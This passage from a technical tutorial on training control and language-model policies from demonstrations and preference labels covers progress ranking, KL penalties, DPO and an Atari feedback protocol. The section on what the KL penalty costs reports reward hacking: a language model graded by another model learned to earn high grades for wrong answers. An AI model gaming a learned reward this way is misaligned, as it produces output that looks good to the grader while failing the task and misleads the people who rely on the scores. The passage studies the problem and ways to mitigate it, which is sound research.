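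Pan and colleagues also object that D-REX's reward model stays fixed while the policy learns, so it has to score situations that none of the noisy runs reached. Their method keeps updating its scoring network on the policy's new behaviour. The objection matters less if trainers use noise labels only to train the initial reward model and then request comparisons of the improving policy's clips, as in the five-step procedure.

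### Running the noisy clone in a learned model

Random actions are harmless in Atari but can break a real robot, so Liu and colleagues run the noisy clone inside their learned model of the robot's surroundings. They compare only runs that start from the same situation. Before requesting any comparisons, they train the reward model on the noise labels and on labels that rank demonstrations above the clone's runs.

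In a simple maze, both versions of their method used 60 labels requested from a synthetic annotator, but one also started from two demonstrations. After 18 training runs, that version reached the goal in all 16 test runs, while the other never did. After 30, both always succeeded. When the policy saw the same maze only as images, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25% to 69%, again over 16 test runs.

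The demonstrations clearly saved time, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise ranking from that of preferring demonstrations. The learned model also required 1,000 exploratory runs for the first maze test and 2,000 for the test with images.

### Measuring progress through a demonstration

Noise ranking has to create bad runs, but an imperfect policy already produces many. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, October 2026) ranks the policy's own runs by comparing them with demonstrations.

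They use a measure called *ordered coverage*, which treats each frame of a demonstration as a stage that the robot should reach in order. An image network converts every camera frame to a list of numbers, and the match $m_j(t)$ between frame $t$ of the run and frame $j$ of the demonstration is close to 1 when the two lists are similar. The coverage of the first $j$ stages is

$$c_j(t) = \max\big(m_j(t)\,c_{j-1}(t),\; c_j(t-1)\big).$$

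The run either keeps its existing coverage or increases it by matching stage $j$ after covering the earlier stages. For a demonstration of $n$ frames, progress at time $t$ is $c_{n-1}(t)\,m_n(t)$, the coverage of all stages before the last multiplied by the match with the final stage.

Suppose a demonstration has three frames, in which the robot grasps a can, lifts it and places it in a bin. At each stage, a run scores 0.9 for its match to the corresponding frame, 0.2 for a neighbouring frame and 0.1 for a frame two stages away. After the grasp and the lift, its coverage of the first two stages is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the robot places the can, the run's progress is 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

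Another run goes straight from the first stage to a position that looks like the last stage. Its coverage of the first two stages is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so its progress is 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.16. A robot that performs the stages in order but more slowly than the demonstrator loses no progress, because coverage does not decrease over time.

### From progress to labels

Progress describes everything the robot has achieved since the start of the run, so a program has to subtract what it had achieved before the clip began. Suppose clip A takes a run from 0.2 to 0.5, and clip B takes another from 0.6 to 0.7:

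| | Progress at four moments | Sum of raw progress | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Clip B | 0.60, 0.63, 0.67, 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Clip A is better because it advances the task three times as far, but summing raw progress would rank clip B higher only because it comes later in its run. When Luu and colleagues summed raw progress in a cube-lifting task, the final policy succeeded in 32.0% of attempts, which was worse than the policy they started with. When they used differences in progress instead, it succeeded in 96.7%.

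The program also scores each clip against several demonstrations and keeps the highest score. For example, a robot may be able to grasp an object from the left or the right. If a clip gains 0.4 against a demonstration from the left and 0.05 against one from the right, it scores 0.4. An average would give it 0.225, penalising it for not matching both demonstrations. Because the program takes the maximum separately for each clip, a run can follow one demonstrator at first and another later. In a task of placing a square nut on a rod, the maximum led to 72.0% success and the average to 52.7%.

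Finally, the program discards pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold. A higher threshold leaves more accurate labels but fewer of them. Of the thresholds the team compared, 0.6 gave the best policy. At 0.95, the labels were almost perfect, but so few remained that performance fell sharply. For each task, the team used the highest of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 that left enough pairs. The scores of clips A and B differ by only 0.2, so they would not have produced a label.

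Progress ranking also needs longer clips than the Atari studies used. On the nut task, success rose from 54.3% with 100-step clips to 71.3% with 150-step clips, probably because very short clips contain little more than small movements.

### Results on robot tasks

Luu and colleagues tested the method on the five simulated tasks of the Robomimic benchmark. They trained each policy by behavior cloning to a success rate of about 40% and recorded 500 of its runs. The program then labelled clips from these runs and from about 120 demonstrations (80 for Tool Hang).

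| Task | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Lift: raise a cube | 96.7% |
| Can: move a can to another bin | 89.3% |
| Square: place a nut on a rod | 72.0% |
| Transport: pass a hammer between two arms | 58.7% |
| Tool Hang: assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it | 56.0% |

Progress-Guided Preference Generation uses the labels in a direct preference loss, without fitting a reward model. The loss makes the policy more likely to take the actions in preferred clips. The results show that the labels are useful for training the policy this way, but they don't show whether a reward model fitted to the labels would stay reliable during long reinforcement learning.

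The team also repeated the procedure with labels computed from each benchmark task's true reward. For this type of policy, progress labels worked about as well as true-reward labels on Lift, Can and Square. They worked better on Transport and Tool Hang, probably because the true reward there is sparse and gives most pairs of clips nearly the same score. Labels from Robometer, the general reward model for robots, came close to progress labels only on Can and led to 40.0% or less on the other four tasks. Robometer had not been fitted to these tasks, whereas progress ranking used demonstrations of each one.

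A few demonstrations are enough for measuring progress. On Lift and Square, success rose quickly as the number of reference demonstrations increased from 1 to 10, and levelled off at 10 to 20. But demonstrations also matter as clips to compare. When the team used them only as references and drew both clips of every pair from the policy's own runs, success rose from 42.7% to 64.7% on Can and from 39.3% to 51.3% on Square, but fell from 44.0% to 32.7% on Lift. The gains on Can and Square were much smaller than in the main experiment, so much of the improvement there depended on having demonstration clips in the training pairs.

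A further test used GR00T N1.7, a robot policy with 3 billion parameters, on ten longer household tasks. With only 5 demonstrations and 20 recorded runs per task, progress labels raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Further cloning on the demonstrations and the successful runs reached 64.8%, even though it used knowledge of which runs had succeeded. Neither method learned to put two coffee pots on a stove, a task in which all 20 recorded runs had failed, even though progress labels can rank failed runs.

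### Where progress ranking goes wrong

Some tasks require the robot to undo a step before it can continue. A robot that has picked up a hook at a bad angle, for example, may have to put it down and grasp it again. A clip of the regrasp shows no progress, so the rule ranks it below a clip of another run that advances, even if regrasping was the best possible move. Luu and colleagues list backtracking as a limitation, along with tasks in which something blocks the camera's view.

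The measure also depends heavily on the image network. Replacing that network with a general-purpose one reduced success on Square from 72.0% to 42.7%, barely above the starting policy's rate.

A more basic limitation is that the demonstrations define what counts as progress. A run that finds a shortcut gets a low score for skipping stages, like the run that scored 0.16 in the three-frame example. Progress ranking can make a policy more reliable at the demonstrator's method, but it gives little credit for a better one. Noise ranking is less tied to the demonstrator's method, though its reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour outside its training data.

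### The labelling rules compared

| Preferred clip | Needs | Assumes | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a demonstration rather than the policy | Demonstrations and runs of the clone | The demonstrator does better in most of the clips drawn | Clips in which the policy does as well or better; visual marks of who is playing |
| From a higher-ranked demonstration (T-REX) | Demonstrations of varied quality and a person to rank them | A clip from a better attempt is usually better | Good moments in bad attempts and bad moments in good ones |
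| From a later attempt by a learner | Recordings of someone or something improving | Later attempts are better | Periods when the learner gets worse |
| From a less noisy run (D-REX) | A clone clearly better than random and a safe place to run it badly | Each increase in noise makes play worse | Noise levels that are equally bad; the size of differences; cases where a random action helps |
| With more progress through a demonstration | Demonstrations of the same task and an image network suited to it | Good behaviour passes through the demonstrator's stages in order | Shortcuts, necessary backtracking and anything the camera cannot see |

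## Optimising the policy without losing what it learned from demonstrations

Once the trainers have a cloned policy and a reward model, they use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's predicted reward. This can erase skills the policy learned from the expert. It can also take the policy into situations unlike any labelled clip, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations helps with both problems, but it limits how much the policy can improve.

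### How reinforcement learning erases cloned skills

A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it on one part of a task changes its behaviour in the others. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, distinguish situations near the start of a task from those the policy reaches only after handling the early ones well. Early in fine-tuning, almost all of the policy's experience comes from the situations near the start. That experience doesn't correct the policy if it gets worse at the later situations, so it may have lost the skills it needs by the time it reaches them.

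A policy for the dungeon game NetHack, cloned from 115 billion recorded steps of a rule-based bot, scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning on the game's reward made it worse, and it did not recover. Adding a loss that kept its action probabilities close to the clone's raised its score to over 10,000. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a similar failure in Minecraft. Without a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, the fine-tuned policy obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. It had probably lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop wood.

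Forgetting also occurs when the set of training problems never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected a language model's successful answers during reinforcement learning, then used supervised learning to train fresh copies on the same answers, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order. The order alone made a difference on mathematics problems, where a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the original order solved 51.9% of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.4% for the shuffled copy.

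### Keeping the demonstrations in the loss

One remedy is to continue training on the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. The algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used, DQfD, minimises

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{Q-learning}}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q).$$

The first term makes the network's values consistent with the predicted rewards. Suppose the reward model assigns a step a reward of 0.05, the best action in the next situation has value 4.0, and γ = 0.99. The target for the step is 0.05 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 4.01. If the network's current value is 3.5, the squared error is 0.26. Ibarz and colleagues combine this one-step target with one that sums three steps of reward before adding an estimated value, so that a reward affects the values of earlier steps sooner.

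The second term is the large-margin loss from the cloning stage, which applies only to demonstration steps and has coefficient λ₂ = 1. The third term discourages large network weights. Hester and colleagues explain that the margin loss alone would leave the values of consecutive situations unrelated, so reinforcement learning would have no usable estimates to improve.

The training data come from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that keeps the policy's last million steps and every demonstration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the 17,949 demonstration steps make up less than 2% of a full buffer, so a batch of 32 steps drawn uniformly at random would often contain none. The program therefore draws each step with a probability proportional to the square root of its priority. A step's priority is the size of its prediction error, plus a bonus of 3 if the step is from a demonstration. If the typical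 error is 0.05, the bonus raises the demonstrations' share to about 12%, or about four steps per batch.

The program recomputes rewards each time it draws a batch from the buffer instead of storing them there, because the reward model trains on new labels after every 100,000 steps and stored rewards would become outdated. A new label on one of the policy's clips can therefore change the estimated value of a move the expert made before training began.

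The margin loss pulls the policy towards the expert's action even where the policy has found a better one. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the loss during training. Scores improved in Enduro, where the expert was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the loss faded, so the team kept it at full weight. The result suggests that the right weight depends on the expert. Trainers who lack a true score could choose the weight by asking annotators to compare clips from policies trained with different weights.

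Trainers also have to choose the situations in which to preserve the clone's behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues compared a loss on stored situations from pretraining with a loss on situations that the current policy reaches. The second loss worked best in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and in a four-stage robot task. The team had pretrained the policies for those two tasks only on later stages, so the second loss made the policy copy a clone that had never learned the early ones. The loss on stored situations let the policy learn the early stages, and the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning did hardly better than training from scratch.

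Demonstrations normally cover a task from its beginning, so a cloned policy is usually closer to the NetHack case. Both losses beat ordinary fine-tuning in NetHack, so a loss on stored demonstrations is the safer choice when it is unclear how much of the task the clone covers.

The policy's own successes can serve as additional demonstrations. Shen and colleagues stored a model's correct answers and kept training it on them, prioritising problems it seldom solved. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 34.4% to 41.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 68.8% to 75.5%. Their method relies on a program that recognises correct answers. With a learned reward, the store could fill up with behaviour that the reward model overrates, which is not a risk with expert demonstrations.

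### Penalising distance from the cloned policy

If a policy outputs action probabilities, trainers can instead charge it for changing them. This *KL penalty* takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an action or a whole answer $y$, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

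where $\pi_0$ is the cloned policy and β is the price of moving away from it. The second sum is zero when the policies are identical.

The best policy has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives as follows. Taking out a factor of −β turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The products $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, so let $Z$ be their sum and define

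$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. Since Z does not depend on π and a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Suppose a cloned policy chooses among three actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Cloned probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
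| Best policy with β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Best policy with β = 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

For β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the cloned probabilities gives 0.50, 0.74 and 0.14, and dividing by their sum, 1.38, gives the third row. With β = 0.25, action C's probability rises to 0.42, but the policy still chooses B more often than C because the clone did.

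If the clone gave a fourth action zero probability, that action's probability would stay at zero however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the reward's exponential by the clone's probability. Real networks rarely output exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million has much the same effect, so the variety of actions the clone produces matters here too.

The penalty discourages adding actions much more than dropping them. Removing action C and rescaling the other two would add a penalty of only −β ln 0.95, about 0.05β, while the penalty for using an action grows without limit as its probability under the clone approaches zero. The penalty therefore keeps the policy among behaviours the clone already showed, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate, but it can let rare skills disappear. Wołczyk and colleagues swap the two policies in their losses, which heavily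 penalises dropping an action the clone uses.

### What the penalty costs

How much a KL penalty helps depends on the quality of the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a second language model graded them from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy after training.

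| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Graded by a model, 0.5B model | Graded by a model, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when the checking program was used. With the grading model, it kept the larger model from collapsing. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to get high grades for wrong answers.

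This difference helps explain conflicting advice about the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without it (β = 0), while *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that removing it is often unwise because the model may drift into incoherent text. A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons is more like the fallible grader than the checking program, so there is a strong case for some constraint here.

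Gradient regularisation instead penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training towards policies whose predicted reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model's mistakes often produce narrow peaks in predicted reward, which this penalty avoids. In a test with preference labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers rose from 26.3% to 52.8% with a KL penalty and to 59.2% with gradient regularisation. The method would not help if the reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region.

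Another option is to reset $\pi_0$ to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, four such rounds with β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.25, the last row of the three-action table. On a summarisation task, however, Ackermann and colleagues could not match the results of resets by lowering β. Resets were less consistent in other experiments, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained with them reached only 49.2% in the GPT-labelled test.

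### Changing fewer weights

Trainers can also leave most of the network unchanged. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) fine-tuned the cloned Minecraft policy by training only adapters (small layers inserted into the network) and the part that estimates values. A KL penalty was still important early in training, since even small layers can change behaviour a great deal. The team reduced the penalty's weight by 0.1% per iteration, which halves it about every 700 iterations.

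Wołczyk and colleagues tested a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in all three of their environments, but other ways of preserving skills did better.

A gentler start is to clone the policy's own best-scored runs before reinforcement learning, as one of the 3D game projects discussed later does. A policy that exactly reproduced the top tenth of the original policy's runs would have a divergence from it of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 over a whole run. It would do nothing that the original never did, but it would copy any of those runs that the reward model had overrated.

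### Fitting the policy directly to preferences

The formula for the best KL-penalised policy also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

An answer's reward thus depends on how much more probable it is under the best policy than under the clone. $Z$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. In the three-action example with β = 1, action C's probability grew by a factor of 1.97 and A's shrank by a factor of 0.73. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1.0, which is the difference between the two rewards.

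Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

The annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, and σ is again the logistic function. Training is supervised learning on a fixed set of labelled pairs, so the policy does not have to generate new outputs. The self-play method SPIN uses a loss of the same form.

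$Z$ cancels only if both answers start from the same situation, and clips from different moments of an Atari game do not. *SP3O* adds that methods of this type need labels on whole trajectories and an environment that responds predictably to actions.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for control tasks that avoids these restrictions by changing the assumption about how people choose. Suppose two clips show a robot that never reaches its goal, but in one it moves towards the goal and in the other away from it. If only reaching the goal earns reward, both clips have a total of zero, although people would prefer the first. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which is how much its actions lose compared with the best possible behaviour. The negative of the regret is the sum of the actions' *advantages*.

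If the objective also rewards randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action equals α ln π\*(a|s), where α is the weight on randomness. The loss is therefore

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t \ln\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t \ln\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right).$$

Probabilities must add up to 1 in every situation, so no unknown $Z$ remains and the clips can start anywhere. This condition also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in a reward model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives a version that replaces each probability with its ratio to the cloned policy's probability. Luu and colleagues used that version to fine-tune robot policies on progress labels.

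On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, contrastive preference learning matched methods based on reinforcement learning. It trained 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters, and with denser comparisons it outperformed them on five of six tasks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward. But Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the visible outcome, an instruction that fits summed reward better. With limited data, many policies can fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from every clip, so contrastive preference learning needs an extra constraint in practice.

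*SP3O* instead collects several labels on each pair and uses the share of votes to estimate the difference in return. If eight of ten annotators prefer one clip, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In most robot and language-model tests, the method did better than a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training, and its lead grew on longer tasks. However, with a fixed labelling budget, collecting ten votes per pair would cover only a tenth as many pairs.

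### Direct methods compared with reward models

DPO is simpler and needs less memory than reinforcement learning, and it can be as good or better when the policy needs to change only a little. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compared the two on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. For the same small divergence from the starting model, DPO had the higher win rate. As training continued, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even though it kept getting better at predicting held-out labels. The reinforcement learning run, which used a reward model, kept improving over the range tested.

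A likely cause is that DPO learns from fixed answers while the policy's own answers change. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separately trained preference model judged newly generated answers more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO policy did. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests addressing this by running DPO on fresh answers, which requires new labels from people or a separate model.

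Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarisation, using one large reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. These are win rates against reference summaries:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% |
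| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% |

Training against a reward model does not always beat DPO. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a supervised fine-tuned Qwen model won 82.0% of decided comparisons after DPO and 73.8% after training directly on a reward. The order reversed for a Gemma model, which won 54.2% after DPO and 75.9% after training on the reward. When training started from finished chat models, both families won only about 47% after DPO, while training on the reward raised this to 72.4% for Qwen and 68.4% for Gemma.

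Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise the more basic objection that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose the clone gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 30%, and training changes these to 3% and 20%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, yet the rejected answer is still almost seven times as likely. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent only if the best KL-penalised policy favours the answers people prefer. That condition can easily fail when β is large. In the three-action example with β = 1, the best policy still chooses the worst action 36% of the time and the best one 10%, so the penalty itself causes part of the problem.

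The reward model is usually worth keeping in the method described here, because the policy has to move far from a weak clone and the reward model can keep scoring its behaviour as it changes. Direct methods make more sense when the clone is already good and the trainers have a fixed set of labels on similar behaviour.

### Choosing the reinforcement learning algorithm

The choice of algorithm depends largely on when the reward arrives. In a game, the reward model scores every observation, so Q-learning can update its estimates after single steps. It can also learn from actions that someone else chose, so demonstrations can stay in its replay buffer. But it has to estimate a value for every available action, which is easy with 18 joystick actions and much harder with the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

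*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the action probabilities directly, mostly using the policy's own recent behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF book, writes their common update as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient is the change to the weights θ that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ measures how good the action was. The update raises the action's probability when $\Psi_t$ is positive and lowers it when $\Psi_t$ is negative. Demonstrations usually influence training through a separate imitation loss or a KL penalty.

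Policy gradients also work when rewards arrive at each step. Christiano and colleagues used one in Atari games, and Ibarz and colleagues compared its scores with those of their Q-learning agent. Neither agent in this comparison used demonstrations. Q-learning scored 1,600 in Enduro and the policy gradient scored 0, but the policy gradient scored higher in Beamrider (10,000 to 3,000) and Q\*bert (13,000 to 5,800). Neither algorithm was better in every game, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of labels.

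A language model typically receives one reward, after the last token. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses the total reward minus an average as $\Psi_t$, so every token in a good answer gets the same credit, including the mistakes. This is adequate if the whole answer is treated as a single action, but it makes learning noisy when an answer or a game involves many separate decisions.

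Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a network that predicts the final reward from each partial answer. A token that raises the prediction gets more credit than one that lowers it. PPO also limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, for example by removing the incentive to raise it by more than 20%. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty is still needed. PPO takes a lot of memory with language models because it must hold the policy, the extra network, which is often as large as the policy, the reward model and a copy of the cloned policy.

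Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each. If four answers score 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The method suits tasks with a single reward at the end, but the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. Shen and colleagues observed this in arithmetic puzzles that replace digits with letters. As the model forgot how to solve some puzzles, all its attempts at them failed, so it could no longer learn from them. Accuracy stopped at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when the model kept training on its stored successes. GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange for a prompt or a simulator but slow for a physical robot.

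## The full protocol and its results in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined cloning, comparisons, automatic labels and reinforcement learning in one procedure and tested it on nine Atari games. They measured the results by each game's true score, which was hidden from the policy.

### The protocol

1. **Clone.** The policy trains on 20,000 batches of steps from the demonstrations.
2. **Run.** The cloned policy plays, and a program draws 500 pairs of 25-step clips at random from its trajectories.
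3. **Label.** The annotator compares the 500 pairs.
4. **Add automatic labels (optional).** The program creates 1,000 further pairs and marks the demonstration clip as the winner in each.
5. **Fit the reward model.** It trains on 50,000 batches of 16 labelled pairs.
6. **Clone again.** The policy trains on another 60,000 batches from the demonstrations, now with rewards from the reward model.
7. **Alternate for 500 rounds.** In each round the policy plays and learns for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels new pairs from that round, and the reward model trains on 6,250 batches drawn from all the labels so far.

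The policy trains on the demonstrations twice because the reward model can't supply useful rewards for Q-learning until the annotator has seen clips of a policy that can already play a little. Hester and colleagues' agent received the game's own rewards from the start, so it needed only one round of pretraining, which lasted 750,000 batches.

The 500 rounds add up to 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play. The policy chooses a random action 10% of the time at first and 1% from the end of the first round onward, so most of its exploration has to come from what it learned by cloning.

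After $T$ steps of play, the annotator supplies labels at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\,000\,000}{T + 5\,000\,000}.$$

This works out at about 53 labels in the first round, 26 in the fiftieth and 5 in the last. Half of the 6,300 labels from these rounds were collected in the first 12 million steps. Christiano and colleagues, who used a similar schedule, describe it as a compromise between training a good reward model early, because the policy starts learning from it immediately, and saving some labels for later to cover the new situations the policy reaches.

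When people supplied the labels, they did so only about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. The policy therefore took more than a million steps at a time without new labels on its latest behaviour.

### The design of the experiment

Six of the nine games came from earlier work on learning from comparisons. The team left out a seventh game from that work, Space Invaders, because they had no demonstrations of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration is hard in them.

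Besides hiding the score, they withheld the signals that normally mark a lost life or the end of a game. Christiano and colleagues had found that such signals reveal part of the task. For example, if a robot's episode ends whenever it falls over, a policy can learn that falling matters without human feedback. Instead, the synthetic annotator penalized any clip in which a game ended, except in Pong, and the reward model had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

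The team compared four main set-ups:

- imitation of the demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning
- comparisons without demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

They ran each of the last three set-ups with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 requested labels. The first batch shrank in proportion, from 500 labels to 250, 125 and 83. Three set-ups, four budgets, nine games and three runs of each make 324 training runs, which needed about a million labels. A person labeling 750 an hour would have taken about 1,400 hours, so a synthetic annotator supplied most of the labels. People supplied the labels in a smaller set of runs. Their results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

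### The scores

The two middle columns below come from runs with 6,800 requested labels. The other two are Hester and colleagues' results for imitation and for deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) with the true reward.

| Game | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | DQfD on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
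| Breakout | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5,903 | no gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Hester and colleagues report scores from the best three million steps of training, averaged over four runs, while Ibarz and colleagues report scores after 50 million steps. This gives Hester's figures a small built-in advantage, so minor differences between the columns mean little.

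### What comparisons added to imitation

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beat imitation. The abstract gives seven of nine. In the results section, combining demonstrations and comparisons did better in eight games, all but Private Eye, and in six games it did better at every label budget. The discussion gives seven again, but for about 1,000 comparisons, so the counts probably refer to different amounts of feedback. With automatic labels and the full budget, the method scored higher than imitation in all nine games.

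The gains from fine-tuning were often large. In Pong, the imitation policy lost almost every point, while the fine-tuned policy won nearly every one. In Beamrider, the score rose more than tenfold. The gains were large partly because the imitation policies were so poor. They had learned from at most 84 minutes of play, and any reward that roughly tracked the score could correct their worst mistakes.

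Private Eye was the exception, partly because its imitation policy was unusually hard to improve on. Even DQfD, which received the true reward at every step, finished with a slightly lower score than pure imitation.

### What demonstrations added to comparisons

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Hero, the policy trained without demonstrations gained nothing from extra labels, which suggests that the labels all covered the same unproductive behaviour. In Q\*bert, a policy can learn a fair amount without demonstrations, but demonstrations plus the smallest label budget still beat the largest budget without them.

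Just 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved scores significantly, and half of them gave results similar to those from the full set.

In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. They hurt in Enduro, where the policy scored 1,600 without them and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Extra labels improved Enduro scores only without demonstrations, probably because the large-margin loss otherwise kept pulling the policy towards a mediocre player's driving.

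Two of the three peer reviewers of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues questioned the decision to keep imperfect demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently. Rohin Shah raised the same issue in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He was surprised that the method favours demonstrations when they conflict with preference comparisons, since people are probably better at judging play than at playing. He suggested using the demonstrations as much as possible but following the comparisons wherever a conflict is detected. This seems right for Enduro, but conflicts are hard to detect in Montezuma's Revenge, where most comparisons are ties and give the reward model little evidence against the expert's demonstrations.

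To summarise all nine games, the team rescaled each score so that 0 was random play and 1 was the best result from any set-up. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 requested labels, the lowest score in any game was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. On this scale, a set-up can score well even in a game where every set-up did badly, such as Seaquest.

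More labels did not reliably produce better play. Without demonstrations, halving the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 raised the score from 3,000 to 4,000 in Beamrider and from 5,800 to 7,800 in Q\*bert. With demonstrations, scores rose with more labels in both games and in the three games with difficult exploration. Scores in Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend with or without demonstrations. Each setting had three runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

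### Learned reward against true reward

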